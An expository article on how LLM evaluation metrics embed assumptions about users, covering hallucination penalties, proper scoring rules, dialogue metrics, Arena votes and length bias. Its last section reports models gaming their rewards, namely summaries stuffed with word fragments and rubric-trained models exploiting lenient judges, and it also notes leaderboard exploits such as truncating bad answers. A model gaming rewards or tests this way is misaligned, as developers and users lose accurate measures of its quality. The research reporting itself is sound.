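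o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but it gives about 12 more wrong answers for each additional right one. GPT-5-mini therefore ranks higher once the scoring rule deducts more than about 0.08 points per wrong answer. o4-mini's lead in accuracy doesn't seem to reflect greater knowledge. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that when both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

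The arithmetic proves that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but it is harder to establish how much of models' actual guessing is due to this scoring. According to the 2026 article, hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, even though accuracy dominated the leaderboards throughout. Developers evidently respond to other pressures too, including complaints from users.

### Stating the threshold in the question

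Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question. Their instruction to the model is to "answer only if you are > t confident", because a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. (They list the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Some human exams have long worked this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also want to change the popular benchmarks, since a few specialized tests of hallucination would have little influence compared with the many that reward guessing.

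If a question states the confidence threshold for answering, a model can adjust when it answers to suit the user the scoring rule assumes, so the same model can do best under every penalty for wrong answers. When the threshold is hidden, a model that often abstains will do best under one penalty and a model that rarely abstains under another.

The 2026 article tested this on four models. The scores below are averages per question on SimpleQA:

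| | Accuracy | Error costs 1, rule not stated | Error costs 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy, but it comes second when each wrong answer loses a point, because it declines more often by default. When the prompt states the rule, Claude falls back to last place and Grok 4 rises from last to second. The middle column suits a user who asks a plain question and gets the model's default caution, while the right-hand column suits one who says how sure the model needs to be. Kalai and colleagues did not design this as a controlled comparison of models, and some of the gaps are small.

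They mainly studied a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and stays silent if its answers disagree. This lowered the accuracy of all four models (Grok 4's fell from 0.49 to 0.36), so a developer judging the method by accuracy would reject it. When the scoring rule was stated and deducted a point for each error, the method raised every model's score.

### Objections

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could therefore learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties and go on guessing the rest of the time. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of systems that search documents before answering, takes the opposite approach for this reason. It charges 4 points for an error but doesn't tell the systems, so that it measures how they behave for ordinary customers. This requires the evaluator to choose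 the customers' threshold, here 80%, without evidence from the customers themselves. (Researchers can ask users what an error would cost them, but few evaluators do.)

Models may also fail to use the threshold they are given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one point, although a higher threshold should lead to more abstentions.

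One possible explanation is that the models didn't know how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this separately by giving them the probability that a candidate answer was correct, stating the rule, and asking whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04. Larger models do better. The four in the 2026 article abstained more as the threshold rose. But when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

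A third difficulty is that the rule has only three outcomes. It gives the same penalty to a date that is a year off as to one that is a century off. It also has no separate score for a hedged answer such as "probably 1958, but check", which many users would prefer to either an unqualified answer or a refusal.

### Benchmarks that penalize errors

Several recent evaluations nevertheless penalize wrong answers, and most use a single fixed penalty. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score", which subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, so c is 1. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, does the same with questions from many fields. It also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

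At launch, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%. Their hallucination rates, the share of the remaining 61% of questions that they answered wrongly, were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 was therefore wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives net scores of roughly 0 and −10. Only three models scored above zero, and one of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, was less accurate than Grok 4 or GPT-5.

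Models have since become much better at declining to answer. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that rate for an unreleased Google model in the benchmark's November 2026 update. If the definition is unchanged and the model answered 45% of questions correctly, it was wrong on only about 2% of all questions. The 4.2% rate is the lowest among models with at least 45% accuracy. Some minimum accuracy is necessary because a model that never answered would have a hallucination rate of zero. The choice of minimum also reflects an assumption about how often users will accept "I don't know".

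### Answers with a stated probability

A system can give each answer along with the probability that it is right, so that users can apply their own thresholds for relying on it. A scorer can then add up the consequences for users with different thresholds.

This is easiest with the rescaled error-price rule that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses. For a user with threshold t, relying on a right answer scores 1 − t, relying on a wrong one scores −t, and ignoring the answer scores 0. These are the earlier scores divided by 1 + c, so the break-even point stays the same.

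Suppose the system states a probability of p. Users whose thresholds are below p rely on the answer, and the others ignore it. If the answer is true, each user who ignores it misses out on 1 − t. If it is false, each user who relies on it loses t. With thresholds distributed evenly between 0 and 1, the total losses are:

- true answer: ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)² ÷ 2
- false answer: ∫ from 0 to p of t dt = p² ÷ 2

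Doubling these gives the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A stated 90% receives a penalty of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The Brier score is thus an average over users with every possible threshold, weighted equally.

A score is *strictly proper* if forecasters can expect the best result only by reporting what they really believe, as Gneiting and Raftery (2004) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) proved the much more general result that, under mild conditions, every such score is a weighted average over thresholds, and the scores differ only in the weights. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a more accessible proof under stricter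 assumptions. The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein interprets the theorem as averaging over the decisions a person might have to make using the probability. Choosing a proper score therefore means deciding how common or important each kind of user is.

The logarithmic score gives a user with threshold t a weight of 1 ÷ (t × (1 − t)). The losses then become:

- true answer: ∫ from p to 1 of (1 ÷ t) dt = −ln p
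- false answer: ∫ from 0 to p of 1 ÷ (1 − t) dt = −ln(1 − p)

A user who needs 99% confidence gets about 25 times the weight of one who needs 50%. This can change which system ranks first. Suppose two systems give the same 100 answers, 98 of them right. One assigns each answer a probability of 99.99%, and the other assigns each 90%.

| Average loss | States 99.99% | States 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.020 | 0.026 |
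| Logarithmic score | 0.184 | 0.149 |

The Brier score ranks the overconfident system first, while the logarithmic score ranks the underconfident one first. Users with thresholds between 90% and 98% should rely on these answers, but only the overconfident system leads them to do so. It also leads users with thresholds between 98% and 99.99% to rely on the answers when they should not. This second range is much narrower, but the logarithmic score weights it heavily enough to decide the ranking. The Brier score's ranking makes more sense for someone choosing a restaurant, and the logarithmic score's ranking makes more sense for an engineer checking the load limit of an elevator.

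Whether users are weighted equally depends on the unit used to measure their gains and losses. If every user instead gained one point from a right answer, as in the original rule, users with high thresholds would have more at stake, and their losses would count for more in the average. The average would still be a proper score, but not the Brier score.

Under both scores, a system also loses nothing when it gives a wrong answer and states a probability of zero, because no user relies on that answer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that when developers trained a small model on either score alone, its accuracy fell below 1% while its stated probabilities looked almost perfect. The derivation suggests fixing this by counting what users gain as well as what they lose. With a stated probability of p, a right answer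 then earns 1/2 − (1 − p)² ÷ 2 and a wrong one earns −p² ÷ 2. A right answer given at 90% confidence therefore earns 0.495, compared with zero for a wrong answer given at 0%.

### Being right every time

All of these scores are averages over questions, usually with one try at each. An average suits a user who can tolerate an occasional failure. The failures may matter more than the average to someone who builds an automated process on a model and doesn't check each result.

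Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how far apart these views can be. Their benchmark has 544 prompts that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. They gave 18 models repeated tries and scored them in several ways. For the five best models:

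| What counts as success | Result | User it suits |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer in the group | 100% | Can recognize a right answer and ask again |
| A right answer on a single try | 96% to 98% | Asks once and tolerates some errors |
| Right answers throughout, across tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% | Can't check the answers |

For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between the first and last of these measures was 80 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so users who send only text may see fewer failures.

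Kelly and colleagues picked questions that models were likely to get wrong, so these figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Each group started from a question that at least one of five models had failed in four tries, and that people would find absurd to get wrong. The gap between the measures is more informative than their level because it shows that a model can be capable of a task without doing it reliably.

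Requiring success on every attempt also assumes that unpredictable failures are worse than predictable ones. If one model always fails on the same 3% of questions and another has a 3% chance of failing each time it answers any question, both average 97%. If they must answer a question correctly four times in a row, the first still succeeds on 97% of questions, but the second succeeds on only 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The stricter rule suits a company that can find the 3% in testing and send those questions to a person. It helps less if the company can't find them, because the first model will keep getting them wrong and asking again will never reveal the problem.

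Kelly and colleagues define reliability as consistently producing correct outputs. Under that definition, a model that says it can't make out the mugs in an image fails just as one that miscounts them does. The two failures are very different for a user who can't check the answers, because only the admission of failure can trigger a human review. A reliability score for that user would have to penalize a confident miscount more heavily.

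## Conversation: reference replies, ratings and preference votes

A factual question usually has an answer that a scorer can look up, but a remark like "Why don't we go see a movie?" might have several good replies, such as a yes, a refusal or a question about what's showing. To score the reply, a designer has to assume something about why the person is talking to the system.

### Comparison with one reference reply

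Early chatbot researchers mostly avoided this question by borrowing measures from translation and summarization. They took one person's reply as the reference and scored each system's reply by the words it shared with that reference. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, use the movie suggestion to show the problem. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A system that replied "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" would score zero on BLEU, a translation measure based on n-gram precision, because the two replies share no words.

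To see how well such measures agree with people, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for the Ubuntu operating system. They collected five possible replies to each and had volunteers rate them from 1 to 5. The table gives Spearman's correlation with these ratings, which has the same scale as Kendall's tau:

| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
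| BLEU, runs of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of averaged word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On the Ubuntu conversations, none of the nine measures tested correlated significantly with the ratings. The raters agreed closely with one another, so differences in taste don't explain the low correlations. The measures did poorly even though one of the five replies was a random line from another conversation, which should have made good and bad replies easier to tell apart.

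Comparing a model's reply with a single reference reply assumes the user wants to hear what one particular person happened to say. Liu and colleagues doubt that adding references would solve the problem, because word overlap would need too many to cover every reasonable reply. They expect word overlap to work better where the content of the reply is already fixed and the system only has to put it into words.

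### Sensible and specific replies

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) evaluated Google's chatbot Meena without reference replies. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. In response to "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other remarks, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The score, called SSA, is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific, so each reply earns 0, 0.5 or 1.

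Like distinct-n, the specificity question penalizes empty replies. Adiwardana and colleagues built a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". The workers found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for the neural chatbot DialoGPT. None of the trivial bot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, while DialoGPT's was 51%.

The equal weights still give considerable credit to vague replies. A bot whose replies were always sensible but never specific would score 50%, almost the same as DialoGPT. The weights can also penalize ordinary good manners. People talking to each other made sense 97% of the time and had an SSA of 86%, so only about 75% of their remarks were specific. Some of the rest were probably what the listener wanted. "I'm so sorry" fits many situations, but someone who has just described a death in the family may not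 want a more specific reply.

SSA therefore assumes a user who is talking for the sake of conversation and wants a lively, humanlike partner. A reply can get the top score without helping the user finish a task. Adiwardana and colleagues validated SSA by showing that its scores closely tracked whether workers found replies "humanlike".

### Whole conversations and engagement

Scoring each reply separately can miss faults that develop over several turns, such as repeatedly returning to the same subject. An alternative is to rate the whole conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues describe a 2019 project by Ghandeharioun and colleagues in which people chatted freely with a bot and rated the conversation for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. An empathy rating is more relevant to someone who wants company than to someone who wants a train time. A rating for overall quality gives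 people more freedom to judge the conversation by their own purpose, but it doesn't identify which reply was at fault.

Engagement measures track behavior, such as how many turns a conversation lasts or how often people come back, instead of ratings. Adiwardana and colleagues note that XiaoIce, a Mandarin chatbot, is a product optimized for long-term engagement, so comparing it with Meena on SSA arguably gives Meena an advantage. Counting turns assumes that people talk to the system because they enjoy it, but someone trying to reset a password is better served by a conversation of two turns than one of ten.

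These assumptions also determine how much credit a system gets for asking a clarifying question, such as whether a user who wants directions to Cambridge means the one in England or the one in Massachusetts.

| Scoring rule | Assumed reason for talking | Effect of the clarifying question |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with one reference | To hear one particular reply | Scores near zero unless the reference asks the same thing |
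| Sensible and specific | To have a natural conversation | Probably earns full marks, while "What do you mean?" earns half |
| Rating of the whole conversation | Whatever the rater had in mind | Costs a turn, but may lead to a better answer |
| Number of turns | To enjoy talking | Gains, even if the question was unnecessary |

Other behavioral measures can contain equally odd assumptions. Arena, the public site for comparing models that began as Chatbot Arena, started a leaderboard for AI agents in June 2026 that uses signals such as file downloads, retries and users' corrections. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, its "steerability" score originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user's correction. A model that made no mistakes earned no credit, which implied that users value a model fixing its mistakes but not avoiding them. In September 2026 Arena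 began scoring every turn that it could judge, so getting things right the first time now counts.

### Preference votes and the Bradley–Terry model

In a preference vote, the voter decides what matters in an answer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure on Chatbot Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and may continue the conversation. The visitor then picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

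The voter is also the person who asked, and so knows what the answer was for, while an outside judge has to guess. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, had three experts judge 100 pairs of answers from a version of the site for models that search the web. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original voters 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement may come from purposes that only the voters knew, and some from careless voting.

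*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that 88.7% of about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a similar French-language site run by the French government, came after a single exchange. When one model asks a clarifying question and the other attempts an answer, a user who votes at that point hasn't seen the better answer the question might have led to. The clarifying question probably loses many of these votes, even when it would have saved the user time.

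Leaderboards usually turn votes into a ranking with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each language model a single rating. In the common scale:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. With only two models, the formula can be turned around to give the gap directly:

A's lead = 400 × log₁₀(A's share of the votes ÷ B's share)

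A model that wins ten votes for every one it loses leads by 400 points.

### One rating for voters who disagree

Suppose one model always writes like answer A, which gives the four vital facts about AARP in 300 characters, and another always writes like B, which gives nine facts in 1,200. If 60% of voters always prefer the brief model and 40% always prefer the long one, the brief model leads by 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. Other situations would produce the same lead:

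| What lies behind the votes | What would serve users best |
|---|---|
| 60% of people always want brief answers and 40% always want long ones | Let each person choose a model |
| Everyone wants brief answers to 60% of questions and long ones to the rest | Choose the length to suit the question |
| Everyone wants the same thing, and the brief model provides it slightly better, but voters make mistakes | Give everyone the brief model |

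The leaderboard puts the brief model on top in every case. If the votes come from two groups with fixed tastes, 40% of people would be better served by the model in second place, but the ranking doesn't show this. Votes also don't record how much the choice matters. Suppose each person who prefers brief answers gains one unit of benefit from getting them, and each person who prefers long answers gains three. Giving everyone the long model would then produce 120 units of benefit per 100 people, compared with 60 for the brief model, even though the long model loses the vote.

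Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, extend the problem to six models, a to f. 60% of users rank the models from a to f, and 40% rank them in the opposite order. The Bradley–Terry ranking runs from a to f, so someone in the minority who tries the top three sees only their three least favorite models. The paper also describes a population with more varied tastes in which everyone's favorite is a, b or c, so the same top three suits everybody. Votes between any two models split the same way in both populations, so the Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish the two populations.

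A single rating also describes these votes badly. Every pair splits 60 to 40. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the fitted ratings put a about 24 points above b and 118 above f. They predict that a beats b 53% of the time and f 66% of the time, instead of 60% for both. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that real Arena votes also break the one-rating assumption. Differences between voters are one possible cause, but the data can't separate their effect from that of two models giving similar answers.

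To protect minorities, Haghtalab and colleagues propose that no more than 1/k of users should prefer any one model outside the top k to all the models in it. In the six-model example, the ranking fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to each of the top three. When they simulated users from Arena's votes in different categories of prompt, the Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes failed for the top four or five models, but rankings from their own method did not. These simulated users differed mainly in the kind of question they asked, so the simulation provides little evidence of how much real people disagree on the same question.

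In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied 115 real Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. They ranked the models from each person's votes and compared the result with the ranking from everyone's votes. The average correlation was only 0.04 with Bradley–Terry ratings and 0.43 with Elo ratings, which are adjusted after every vote. They take this as strong evidence that people's preferences differ. However, some of the difference between individual and overall rankings must be noise. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so a few dozen votes give a poor estimate of anyone's ranking, even someone who shares the majority's tastes exactly. The large difference between the Bradley–Terry and Elo results, which come from the same votes, also suggests noise.

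### What sways voters

On average, voters do seem to share a preference for longer answers. Miroyan and colleagues added the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model for about 12,000 votes on search-assisted answers. Length had a coefficient of 0.334, where a positive number means that longer answers tend to win. For simple factual lookups, the coefficient was less than half that, at 0.156. This fits the idea that someone checking a fact wants less to read than someone asking for an analysis.

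On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues estimated the effects of several features together, while also allowing for which model wrote each answer. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on each feature:

| Feature | All votes | After one exchange | After several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | 16.8% | 16.2% | 13.7% |
| Bold text | 11.0% | 15.8% | 3.1% |
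| Length | 8.3% | 10.9% | 7.7% |
| Headings | 6.8% | 8.6% | 3.5% |

Bold text has much less influence in longer conversations. That may be because people stop being swayed by it, but those who keep talking may also differ from those who stop, or have different questions. The effect of length was 44.6% among shorter answers and 6.3% among longer ones. This pattern would appear if voters wanted a complete answer and lost interest in extra words once they had one.

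Citations are weaker evidence that an answer helped the reader. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether the web pages cited in about 800 conversations supported the claims attached to them. In predicting votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. But irrelevant citations don't help the reader, so the most likely explanation is that many voters saw the links and didn't open them. Wu and Aji report a similar problem with deliberately flawed answers in *Style Over Substance*. Judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

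### Model judges and length

Model judges often favor longer answers too. On medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. In simulated conversations of six turns, the difference was 3 places. These comparisons held the question and the judge constant but not the content, so some of the advantage may reflect better content.

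*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested padding separately from completeness. It gave five judges 50 pairs in which the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts, and other pairs in which the shorter answer was missing something. All five could recognize the more complete answer. Claude slightly preferred the unpadded answers, so model judges do not always favor padding.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared how often model judges and people chose the longer reply in several languages. GPT-4o-mini chose it 11.3 percentage points more often than people did, while two smaller models chose it about 2 points less often. When people called a pair a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer reply 68.7% of the time. That figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, so a correction for length developed in one language may not suit another.

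### Removing the effect of length

AlpacaEval, a test with 805 instructions, shows how much a judge's taste for length can distort a score. GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, and the score is the percentage of wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model itself to write more or less, and compared the results with its normal answers:

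| Instruction to the model | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise but include everything necessary | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The controlled rate comes from a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a win:

chance of winning = logistic(model + length + instruction)

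The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The model term represents the model's general strength, and the instruction term accounts for some tasks being harder than others. The length term grows with the difference in length but levels off when the difference is large. After fitting all three, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. If two models are otherwise equal and the one with longer answers has a length term of 0.76, it wins 68% of the time before the adjustment and 50% after it.

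A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places on the leaderboard. Several open models with long answers fell eight places. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking increased from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. The closer match suggests that the judge had favored long answers more than Arena's voters did, although the voters favor them too.

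The adjustment created a new way to cheat. If a developer cuts a model's bad answers down to a few characters, the regression can attribute the losses to their length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the original win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term brought the length-controlled rate down to 12.2%.

Chatbot Arena applied the same idea to human votes in August 2024, when it introduced *style control*. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang extended the Bradley–Terry model to account for differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. They measure the length difference as a proportion, so 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Length had by far the largest effect. With style controlled,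 GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

Compar:IA now applies style control by default. Zilinskas and colleagues recorded its live ranking in July 2026 with the control off and on:

| Model | Control off | Control on |
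|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

Arena corrects its ratings differently in different settings. In August 2025 it returned its search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 it added corrections for some votes from ordinary chats, where voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

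### Is a taste for length a bias?

Correcting for the left-hand position is easy to justify because position doesn't affect how useful an answer is, but a longer answer may well be more useful. Answer B contains five facts about AARP that A leaves out, and a student might vote for it because of them. A regression that accounts for length but not facts will attribute some of those votes to length and deduct them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better. Dubois and colleagues likewise call it a simplifying assumption to compare answers as if they were equally long.

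Removing the effect of length therefore assumes that users don't value it, or anything that comes with it. This applies to brevity too. Suppose many models compete, each model's answers vary in length, and 60% of voters always choose the shorter answer. The regression would estimate the advantage of brevity and remove it. A model that leads by 70 points only because it is brief would end up level with its rivals, although most voters prefer it.

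Leaving the effect of length in the scores assumes that longer answers benefit the voters who prefer them, and that the same is true of other users. The citation results are a reason to doubt that voters benefit. Voters compare two answers once, often without having to act on either, and may reward an appearance of thoroughness that they would find tiresome every day. Developers can also exploit such preferences. In 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customized "to optimize for human preference", according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025).

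Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusted rankings agree better than raw ones with measures of ability that don't use votes. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and adjusting for everything they measured lowered it to 0.64. The formatting adjustment also gave slightly lower correlations with six other benchmarks, though none of these differences was clearly more than chance. These results undercut the claim that controlling for style reveals a model's real ability. They don't show that the raw ranking serves users better, because a benchmark of hard science questions can't measure whether someone wanted a short answer or a long one.

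An experiment that changed an answer's length or formatting while keeping its content fixed would show whether presentation itself wins votes, but not whether the people who voted for the longer version were better off reading it. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, which lets readers see how much the choice of ranking matters. But each ranking is based on an average of all voters' preferences. The 40% who want long answers would learn more from a ranking based only on the votes of people who share that preference.

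## What models learn when the score becomes the reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model write several answers to a question, scores each one, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer repeats this for thousands of questions. In a common method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the adjustment depends on how each answer's score compares with the average for all the answers to the same question. Suppose a model writes the four AARP answers, and the reward is the share of all nine listed facts that an answer contains. B scores 1, A and D score 0.44, and C scores 0.33, so the average is 0.56. Training makes B more likely and the others less likely. If the reward were the vital-only score, A, B and D would all score 1, and only C would become less likely.

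A leaderboard applies a scoring rule to existing answers, while training on that rule searches for new answers that score well, including kinds the rule's designer never considered.

### Summaries that match words

Summarization researchers saw this early, when they used ROUGE as a reward. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained models to summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles in three ways: by imitating human summaries, with ROUGE-L as a reward, and with both combined. Crowd workers then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

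| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

A developer who chose by ROUGE-1 would have picked the model that readers liked least. Its summaries tended to end in short, broken sentences. One about the racing driver Jenson Button ended with fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps" and "And", yet it scored 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the imitation model's summary. Rewarding word overlap did not encourage the model to finish its sentences. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

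Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared ROUGE with a reward based on people's votes. They drew many summaries of a Reddit post from one model and kept the highest-scoring one, so drawing more summaries meant optimizing harder. Quality, as people judged it, peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected by ROUGE. ROUGE also became less informative as models improved. It agreed with people on about 57% of pairs of summaries from models trained by imitation, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs from a model trained on votes.

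### Judges that misapply the rubric

In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right, and developers can use the result as a reward. No such check exists for medical advice or an explanation of a scientific concept, so many developers now use rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes rubric rewards for text, software agents, images and audio. The reward is often a weighted sum of scores on the rubric's criteria, and part of its appeal is that developers can read those criteria to see what is rewarded.

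A rubric-based reward can go wrong in two ways. The judge may credit an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that omits something that matters to users. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions.

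GPT-4o-mini was the training judge in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judge's verdicts but did not influence training. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as incorrect if all three panel members rejected it.

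| Training judge | Incorrect new credits, medicine | Incorrect new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21% throughout | 19% to 28% throughout |

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off. The medical model's HealthBench score also stopped improving. It rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge instead, the final score was 0.316. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the trained model learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's errors just as much, so the problem wasn't limited to a very small model.

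The judges made three kinds of error about equally often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a loose match. For example, if a criterion requires a recommendation and the reason for it, a judge might give credit for the recommendation alone. The rubric was written for a user who wants the reason, but the model is rewarded as if the user doesn't, and it learns to answer accordingly.

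Stopping training early limits the damage, but the reward doesn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no panel. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises while the model is learning what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

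In the same exercise, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions when it could read the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Training with GPT-4o-mini as judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The model could already do much of what the rubrics required when it could read them. Without them it had to guess the requirements, so training can reward a model for including everything that might be on the list.

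### What the rubrics left out

Even with the stronger judge, training produced answers that suited the rubric better than the reader. The panel compared the medical model's answers with those of the original model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, its members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7, again without the rubric:

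| | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics covered. They had a language model classify about 13,000 criteria. Those that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, held 90.2% of the weight, while those about avoiding something, such as a false or invented statement, held 8.6%. This imbalance is understandable, since a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead or bore someone.

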